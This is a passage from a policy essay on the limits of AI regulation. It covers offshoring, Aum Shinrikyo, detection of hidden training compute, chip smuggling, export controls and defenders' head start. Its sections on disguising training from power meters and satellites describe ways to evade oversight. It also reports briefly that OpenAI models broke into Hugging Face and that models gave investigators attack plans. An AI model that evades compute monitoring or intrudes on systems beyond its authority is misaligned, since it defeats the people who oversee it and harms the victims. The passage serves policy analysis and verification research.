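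Nussbaum also compares AI with shipping. Many shipowners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. He argues that if they can avoid rules even though ships are huge and anyone can track them, regulators will find software much harder to control. American states compete in a similar way, with Delaware attracting companies and South Dakota attracting trusts.

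The comparison with ships is less discouraging than Nussbaum suggests. When a ship flying Panama's flag unloads in Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors can board it and detain it if it is unsafe. The EU's AI Act works similarly: a developer that moves to Bermuda still has duties if it offers its model to Europeans. A large training run also needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and people who know how to use them, and registering a company abroad doesn't move any of these.

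Tax havens have become less useful too. Banks in more than 100 countries and territories now report foreigners' accounts to the tax authorities in the owners' home countries. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated in 2023 that this reporting had cut offshore tax evasion by the wealthy to about a third of its former level in less than ten years. Governments have no comparable system for reporting training runs. Nussbaum hopes large technology companies, joint task forces, journalists and whistleblowers will do some of this work, but warns that they may not succeed.

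His essay argues by analogy and describes no actual case. There is also no well-known example of a large private training project that its owner kept secret until somebody exposed it, but that is weak evidence that no secret projects exist. Epoch AI notes that models trained with less compute are less likely to be publicly documented, and a model that its owner never released or discussed might leave no public record. High-Flyer didn't hide its cluster, yet few people outside China paid attention to it before DeepSeek became famous.

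Somebody who wants a model for private use has less reason to move abroad, because the European duties and the Californian penalty probably wouldn't apply at home either. Moving would mainly help someone who feared a search of the data centre, and that person would then depend on the new country's government.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known case of a rich private group secretly building weapons of mass destruction predates modern AI. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect led by Shoko Asahara, had about 10,000 followers in Japan in the mid-1990s and claimed many more in Russia. Members who joined its communes gave it their property, and it ran businesses, including a chain of computer shops. Estimates of its wealth ranged from several hundred million dollars to more than $1 billion. It reportedly spent about $30 million on chemical weapons, a sum that would now pay for a training run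 at the European threshold.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo recruited science graduates and built a plant near Mount Fuji to produce 70 tonnes of the nerve agent sarin. The plant never worked as planned, and the sect made only tens of kilograms. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the sect. Eight people died, one of them years later. On 20 March 1995 members released it on the Tokyo subway. Fourteen people eventually died and thousands sought treatment.

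Aum avoided the police for years, although it hid its crimes poorly. In 1989, members murdered a lawyer who was preparing a case against the sect, along with his wife and baby son. Police found a sect badge in the family's home but treated them as missing. Aum had become a registered religious corporation a few months earlier, which gave it tax advantages and made officials wary of interfering. After the Matsumoto attack, the police concentrated on a local man whose wife had been poisoned. They later found chemical traces of sarin in soil near the sect's compound, but Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until April 1995, a month after the Tokyo attack.

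On New Year's Day 1995, the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the discovery of the sarin traces, and Aum destroyed most of its stock and stopped production. When members later learned that police raids were close, they hurriedly made an impure batch for the subway attack. The attack would probably have killed many more people if the sect had still had its earlier supply. The episode suggests that a group with no reputation worth protecting can still fear discovery.

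*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that a group like Aum Shinrikyo could do far more damage with AI, because a model could guide people who lack specialist knowledge. It also says that some models without safeguards against biological weapons already outperform experts on many virology tests. Aum's record partly supports this concern. The sect's attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths, but with better advice they might have killed people.

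But Aum already had money and trained chemists, and it still failed at much of the practical work. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study and stressed how much depended on hands-on skill that people can't easily learn from documents. A model might help with some of that, though the group would still need a building, equipment and materials. A compute threshold wouldn't help find such a group today, because the group could download a model instead of training one. The police would have to look for the building, equipment and materials, which they could have found in Aum's case in 1994.

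### What researchers expect of the first AI-enabled attack

Some terrorist groups have used AI for years. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who told her that the group had worked AI into its operations. She also cites a US Government Accountability Office test, published on 18 November, in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will adopt AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

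In October 2026 Juelich, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and their colleagues published the Belfer Center study *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a much larger cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. In the interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper explains that the study defines a major attack by thresholds like those in SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Tokyo subway attack would probably have qualified because of the number of serious injuries.

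Casper expects the terrorists to use either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. This forecast is broad, since it covers most of the world's models, but it excludes a model the terrorists trained themselves. If he is right, they will depend on a model somebody else developed, and that developer's decisions about safeguards and release will matter even if no AI law could have deterred the terrorists.

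## Finding hidden AI computing and cutting off its supplies

A government has to find the computers before it can stop someone from training a dangerous model. Koonin doubts that it can find them. He writes that a national AI programme has no "unique observable footprint", and that training a model on a rented cluster looks, from outside, just like running a weather forecast. He thinks "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined actor.

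Koonin claims that outsiders can't find the computers and couldn't tell what the computers were doing even if they found them. Whether he is right depends mostly on how much computing is involved.

### The size of a training run

The number of chips a run needs depends on how long the owner is willing to wait:

chips = FLOP ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

An H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) gives about 1.6 kilowatts each, including cooling.

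| Activity | H100s | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Training with 10^27 FLOP in 90 days | 320,000 | 420 to 510 megawatts |
| Training with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 42 to 51 megawatts |
| Training with 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 3,200 | 4 to 5 megawatts |
| Running GLM-5.2 on one server | 8 | 10 to 13 kilowatts |

The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026". A training run of 10^26 operations would need less than a twentieth of that power. But even a 10^25 run uses as much electricity as about 4,000 American homes, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the owner must remove.

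An owner could use fewer chips and take longer, but only up to a point. If a run takes too long, somebody who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. Parshall uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (h + s + i)

Here h, s and i are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, of the efficiency of training methods and of spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At today's rates the answer is about four and a half months. For a private owner with a fixed budget, i is zero and the answer is about eight and a half months. A training run of 10^26 operations lasting eight and a half months would need about 11,000 H100s and 15 to 18 megawatts.

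### What satellites can see

Governments can photograph a site from space without permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones.

Cooling equipment gives a large data centre away. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water chillers beside it. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers next to a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

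The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its sample, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies have better images and may do better. However, the figure assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult, but they can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

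A training run of 10^25 operations could therefore escape detection by satellite even if its owner took no precautions, but a run of 10^26 probably could not unless its owner worked hard to hide it. If the hypothetical heiress who spends $300 million on a model above California's threshold housed the chips herself, the building would be conspicuous.

Satellite images are also useful for sites that nobody hides. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with the companies' announcements. The images didn't always match the announcements, and the federation warns against relying only on official timelines, permits and company publications.

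A few people have suggested that a state might hide its data centre under the sea. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined an underwater site with 100,000 H100 chips, which they expect to need 150 to 200 megawatts. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would be unlikely to notice the heat. Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Many such faults need somebody to unplug or clean a part by hand.

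Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a site would need. Teague and colleagues therefore think outsiders would most likely notice the project during construction or maintenance. A state with enough money could still build one, but they consider an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building more likely.

### What electricity meters can show

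A government has more options on its own territory, because it can obtain records from electricity companies. These records could help it find smaller sites, including those in projects that divide training among many sites. In such projects, each site trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges results with the others.

Parshall considers sites as small as 16 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and three co-authors, would let owners keep clusters up to that size unregistered. With cooling, 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts day and night, about as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power at night than during the day. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had similarly constant demand. A small AI site with its own meter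 would therefore be fairly easy to pick out.

If the site is inside a larger business, its demand disappears into that of its host, and somebody has to go and look. Random inspections work better than one might expect, because inspectors need to find only one of the sites:

chance of missing them all = (1 − share of premises inspected)^(number of hidden sites)

Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American premises use enough electricity to hide a 16-chip site. A 10^26 run spread over two years would need about 130 such sites. If inspectors visited 2,650 premises a year at random, they would cover about 2.3% of the total in two years, and the chance of missing every site would be 0.977^130, or about 5%. A 10^25 run needs only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to visit about 24,000 premises a year to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one. American workplace safety inspectors make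 about 30,000 visits a year in total.

These figures exclude sites that generate their own power and assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. Nobody currently has the job of making such visits. Parshall sets aside the privacy questions, though he notes that American law protects businesses from searches less than it protects homes.

Electricity companies have tracked down hidden power use before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, roughly as much as 16 H100s. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, compared meter readings at different points in its network to find where the power was going, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

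Whether a 95% chance of discovery is enough depends on who is hiding. By Parshall's reckoning, a rational evader goes ahead only if

chance of getting caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter if the gain equals the penalty, but the chance has to be 95% if the gain is 19 times the penalty. A company would rarely value a secret model that highly, but a government might if it expected the model to decide a war.

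### Telling training from other work

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether an electricity meter outside the owner's control could show what a data centre's computers are doing, which is the issue in Koonin's weather-forecast example. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls regularly. A data centre that answers customers' requests doesn't show this pattern, because the requests arrive at random.

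In simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs that weren't disguised, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight strategies for hiding the signal. The most effective hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the meter detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computing.

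All the power data came from a mathematical model, not a working data centre. The study also compared training with the everyday running of AI models. Other equipment with a similar rhythm sets off the detector too, so Koonin's weather forecast might still be mistaken for training, or training for a weather forecast. Someone also has to install the meter, which requires knowing where the data centre is.

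The rented cluster in Koonin's example is also less anonymous than he suggests. At October's price of $2.74 an hour for each H100, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $19 million. Satellite images wouldn't show that spending, but the cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they use.

### Sales records and people

Investigators can look for hidden computing by tracing AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced. That would be enough for thirty clusters, each large enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, but it is a rough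 upper limit and not evidence that any such cluster exists.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located just 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also asking the suppliers of other parts, since a data centre needs much specialised equipment besides chips. It adds that a well-hidden site whose owner kept good security would be hard to find by any of these methods.

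People can reveal a project that has no visible building. Scher and Thiergart mention spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors, and think governments could have all of these working within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking whether a country is observing limits on AI research, some aimed at covert projects. Splitting a project among more sites makes each site harder to see but requires more people. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need a technician about once a year, so 130 sites would keep one or two people working full time. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice the equipment.

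Researchers disagree somewhat about how well all this would support an international agreement. Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need large investments. Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried about undeclared sites. They expect that if an agreement had to cover ever smaller amounts of computing, inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden chips long before they lost control of known ones.

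### Nuclear and biological weapons

Koonin ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. He ranks nuclear weapons as the easiest to detect, because they require large plants and rare materials. Biological weapons are in the middle. A laboratory is easy to hide, but companies that make DNA can notice an order for a dangerous sequence, and a government preparing to use a disease might first vaccinate its own people. He ranks AI as the hardest to detect, because inspectors have nothing to look for.

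Nuclear inspection has also failed at times. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits a country's declared sites and checks that no uranium or plutonium is missing. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting those sites, and they discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's members approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but joining is voluntary.

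The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more discouraging precedent. The 1972 treaty that bans such weapons has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which helped to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat.

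The programme's buildings were large enough for American satellites to photograph, but a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Western governments suspected a weapons programme, especially after Sverdlovsk, but understood its scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

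A large AI training site is easier to find than a weapons laboratory because it can use 45 megawatts of electricity, more than most laboratories use. But its purpose, like that of the Soviet plants, is hard to tell from outside. Kimpson's meter might show that a government is training a model, but not whether the model is for designing medicines or attacking power stations. A treaty that depended on a model's purpose would need inspectors inside the building or a defector like Pasechnik.

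Koonin's ranking also treats AI as a single activity. Running a downloaded model belongs at the far end, where he puts AI, but training a frontier model belongs much closer to nuclear weapons, partly because it too requires something scarce, in this case advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. A government that can influence these suppliers can therefore restrict the supply of chips, even if it never finds a hidden data centre.

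### Chip export controls

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls are binding law, and breaking them can be a crime, but their strictness has varied. In April 2025 the government extended them to the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It reversed this decision in July, and China then restricted imports of the H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) noted that the controls had loosened again on paper.

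Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing in the country, and enough for twenty clusters that could each complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

The range is so wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI counted court cases and news reports involving almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them unproven allegations. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light, with a range of 10% to 80%. It made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their similarity is reassuring, though both methods rely partly on the same cases. An analyst at the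 newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000.

Prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company. The US Department of Justice accuses him of sending export-controlled servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

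American courts can punish people on the American side of the trade, but selling the chips is not illegal inside China. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 70 distributors were offering them online. The controls probably still raise prices, since smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without the controls, so the amount of smuggling alone can't show that the controls failed.

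Export controls also depend on where the buyer is. A sale inside the United States needs no export licence, so a rich individual in Texas can buy the chips. The controls may slow down the Chinese army, but they were never meant to stop domestic buyers. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

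### Customer checks by cloud companies

A customer who can't import chips can often rent them. According to Epoch AI, American export law generally lets Chinese customers use chips in data centres outside China, unless they are on a sanctions list or put the chips to a prohibited use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* suggests that Chinese customers rent the equivalent of about 670,000 H100s, but stresses that nobody knows the real figure. If this estimate is roughly correct, China rents about as much computing as it has smuggled. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its own estimate of China's total as reliable only to within a factor of ten, mainly because of remote access and smuggling.

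Customer identity checks would at least tell governments who is renting computing power. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks already do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still listed identity checks as a proposal, and only two of the eight plans for international agreements they compared included them.

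The checks would work best for big customers. Few people rent 3,200 H100s for three months, so a cloud company could afford to investigate each one. Providers would need to compare records, because a provider that saw only part of a job might not recognise it. A criminal who rents a single server for several hundred dollars a day would be harder to pick out, because many other customers have similar bills. If he uses a hacked company's account, as the China-linked group that Google described may have done, an identity check would lead to that company.

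### Chip location checks

A government could also require exported chips to prove where they are. The chip exchanges a coded message with a server whose position is known, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, and in optical fibre they cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance ≈ 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer.

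Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's own check of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled, though it gives them less weight than chips that appear in an indictment. A location check would show whether the missing chips are in China, or at least that they aren't where they should be.

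Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on chips in May 2025. That December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed tracking software that customers could choose to install. Seven of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026 included a register of chip locations, but none of these plans was law. Location checks would also not stop a lawful owner from using a chip in the right country to commit a crime.

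### Limits on publishing and hosting models

Export law can apply to models as well as chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

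The department acted against Anthropic in June 2026 without that rule. According to Mayer Brown (2026), it used its powers to place interim controls on emerging technologies and to inform a company that a particular export requires a licence. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere, though Anthropic had also agreed to more safeguards before the government lifted the restriction.

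Khawam accepts that developers lose control of open-weight models once they publish the weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints." This is a narrower claim than saying that governments can recall a model. Before publication, the chokepoint is the developer. Afterwards, there is no single supplier of the weights to control, but people still need chips to run them, and many rely on hosting companies.

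Limits on hosting would hurt some developers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's strategy for open models, giving away the weights and selling the services around them, to Huawei's strategy in telecommunications. A country that banned those services would reduce the developers' income, but the ban wouldn't affect the fraudster in Lyon, who has the weights on his own computer.

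In the summer of 2026 some American officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation. An article in Tech Policy Press describes the industry's campaign against the idea and agrees that a ban would be a mistake, but says developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. An essay in Just Security warns that shutting down American open models probably wouldn't slow China and would lead the rest of the world to adopt Chinese ones.

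Requiring a licence to publish model weights might also conflict with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include speech protections in case they do.

### Small sites and private copies

Projects to build AI of a given ability will probably become harder to find with these tools. If training methods keep improving at their past rate, then in a little over two years the same ability will need a tenth of the computing. Scher and Thiergart add that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. Over the same period, the two trends together would shrink a 45-megawatt site to less than 2 megawatts, well below what satellites reliably detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large runs could become hard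 to detect within a decade if developers get better at spreading training over many sites. New frontier models will probably still need huge sites, but a government worried about a fixed level of ability would have to look for smaller and smaller ones.

Running a finished model already uses too little electricity to be found this way. The eight H100s that can run GLM-5.2 use 10 to 13 kilowatts. That would attract attention in a private house. Sacramento's electricity company used to give the police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, because it suspected them of growing cannabis. But it would look normal in a business, since about 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. The same server could do the $500 fine-tuning job from the previous section in less than a day. Koonin's description of a bedroom laboratory fits this kind of work,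 although the work would be less noticeable in an office.

Once a model has been trained, only controls on its use remain. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty of these, including ways to monitor requests, verify which model a provider is running and block misuse. Fifteen use technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially, though it may not be reliable enough for regulators. Ansari rated the controls himself. A second person checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

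Most of these controls work only if the company or agency running the model cooperates. American or European law can usually compel a domestic provider to cooperate, and the controls then work reasonably well against customers with low or medium skill. Ansari found none of the twenty controls adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Controls outside the model, such as account bans, can still work after fine-tuning has removed the safeguards inside it, but only while the model stays on the provider's computers.

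## Whether uneven reach defeats the case for national rules

Most of the controls described so far don't affect a downloaded model on a private server, and none of them gives one country command over another country's ministry. Some critics conclude that governments shouldn't regulate AI development at all. Whether that follows depends on what a rule does to everybody else:

net benefit = harm prevented among those it binds − cost of complying − harm it adds elsewhere

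The harm done by people who ignore a rule is a reason to reject it only if the rule makes that harm worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that hackers whom a law can't reach cause $900 million of damage a year and careless companies cause $100 million. A law that halves the companies' damage would save $50 million a year and is worth having if it costs less than that, even though 95% of the total damage would remain.

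Many laws work despite considerable cheating. The United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in most aerosol cans in 1978 because they damage the ozone layer, and a worldwide treaty followed in 1987. In the 2010s, factories in eastern China were still releasing large amounts of one banned CFC, and emissions fell after scientists published the evidence. The ozone layer is recovering despite these violations. AI is a harder case because scientists can measure CFCs in the air and manufacturers had substitutes for them.

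Critics therefore have to show that AI rules are too burdensome or do harm elsewhere. Their main arguments are that the rules put people who obey them at a disadvantage, drive development to places where developers take less care, and create a false sense of safety.

### The burden on people who obey

Koonin thinks that slowing only Western developers would give the lead to less accountable states. He calls this "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution." Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that when a government restricts what AI companies can release, it burdens those companies and their honest customers instead of the criminals who might misuse the tools.

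Computer security offers a precedent. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among about 40 countries, added software for breaking into computers to its control list. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how this hindered researchers who share details of software flaws across borders, and companies that pay outsiders to find them. Criminals presumably ignored the licensing requirement. After protests, the United States declined to implement the text as written, and the countries narrowed it, which reduced the burden on researchers and companies.

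Rules can also discourage new products. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Not all of this was necessarily a loss, since some of the missing apps may have been the kind the law was meant to stop.

California's SB 53 requires much less of companies. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about three months after the law took effect, so the law evidently doesn't prevent rapid progress. But nobody knows how fast the company would have moved without it, and a law that required approval before release could slow progress far more.

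### Whether developers move abroad

Koonin expects an AI company that can't tolerate its supervisor to leave, but he names no company that has done so. The Chinese start-up Manus did move its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but press reports linked the move to American limits on chips and on investment in Chinese AI. Those limits targeted China and had little to do with safety, and Manus built its product on other companies' models. No frontier developer is known to have left California because of SB 53.

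European rules seem to have affected where companies offer their products more than where they develop them. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the data protection authority intervened, then brought it back with more privacy controls. In 2024 Meta withheld image-capable versions of Llama from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Neither company moved its research.

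Older industries provide more evidence. In 2017, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed studies of environmental rules and found that strict rules had only small effects on where companies built their plants. An AI company might be easier to move than a steelworks, but its data centres and staff are hard to move.

Users can switch models much more easily than developers can change countries, so rules on hosted models probably push some misuse towards downloaded ones, as with the hacker in the Talos logs.

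### False comfort

Koonin also warns that attempts at comprehensive control will produce "the illusion of safety without substance." A government that believes it has solved the problem might neglect its hospitals and power stations.

Economists have tested a similar idea on drivers. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people would respond to car safety rules by driving less carefully. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat belt laws in 2003 and found that the laws saved lives, with no significant sign of more careless driving. Governments may not respond to rules as drivers do, and there is no comparable study of AI rules.

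Kapoor and Narayanan explain why a government might restrict AI companies and do nothing more. A president acting alone can restrict companies, and voters like to see the burden fall on the firms that create the risk. Protecting schools, hospitals and small towns requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government finds difficult. But the government could also neglect that protection if there were no AI law. In 2026 the White House did some work on both oversight of AI companies and protection. It set up voluntary testing of new models in June, and in July it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks software flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them.

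The danger of false comfort is mainly a reason to be honest about what a law can do. Koonin recommends this himself.

### Accidents at the leading companies

A company within reach of the law can be dangerous too, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed. According to OpenAI (2026), the pre-release model involved was an internal research prototype that it never intended to publish. A law that applied only to released models or to customers' use of AI would not have covered it. SB 53 does cover internal use, but mostly by requiring reports, and it didn't prevent the break-in.

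Reporting duties can still help outsiders learn from a failure. OpenAI published its investigation on 26 August, alongside reports from two independent research firms. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. A regulator with the power to demand documents wouldn't have to rely on what the company chose to publish. It would have no such power over a criminal gang, but no gang caused this incident.

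### How restraint buys time

Another reply to the critics is that a restriction can be useful even if it fails after a few months. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a new ability appearing in the best models and becoming widely available. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. She doesn't think governments can restrict a dangerous ability indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once somebody has achieved it.

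In the simplest version, the benefit depends on the head start, meaning the time before attackers get a comparable model, and on the time defenders need to fix their weaknesses:

months of exposure = months needed to fix − months of head start

Defenders who can fix a flaw within their head start are not exposed. With a five-month head start, that includes a company that needs two weeks. A head start that is too short still reduces exposure. A volunteer project that needs ten months is exposed for five, instead of the full ten if everyone had received the model on the first day.

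The head start only helps defenders who can start work before the public release. A small hospital that has to wait for that release gains nothing from it, and a foreign intelligence agency may get a comparable model first. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows that restriction then gives the agency an advantage. If a hostile state already has a good enough model, withholding a similar one doesn't weaken that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The restriction could still be worthwhile because it keeps the model from less capable criminals.

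Commey also allows for luck. If attackers and defenders each have a constant chance of succeeding every month, and the developer doesn't release the model in the meantime, the chance that a given defender finishes first is

chance = A ÷ (A + D)

If attackers need five months on average to get a comparable model, a defender who needs two months on average to put a fix in place has a 71% chance of doing so first, and one who needs ten months has a 33% chance. In one of Commey's examples, attackers take three months on average and defenders two years. The defender's chance is only 11%, and extending the restriction beyond a year hardly improves it.

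Nobody has measured the figures that determine whether early access for defenders is the best policy. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Giving selected defenders a head start before public release was best in 31% of them, and publishing the weights immediately with safeguards was best in 44%. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models the choice as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker, early release to defenders was best in 80% to 95% of runs. Giving both sides the same model at the same time helps the attacker more, because a defender has to build and test a fix while an attacker needs only a working exploit. That reasoning is plausible, but the paper's inputs are estimates from language models, and Commey says his inputs are illustrative.

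### Project Glasswing

The best real test so far is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before similar models became common. After one month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Their head start over downloadable models lasted less than five months, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

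Nobody outside the project can say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners fixed in time. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing it. The available examples are encouraging. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Five months was probably long enough for organisations like these to fix many of their flaws.

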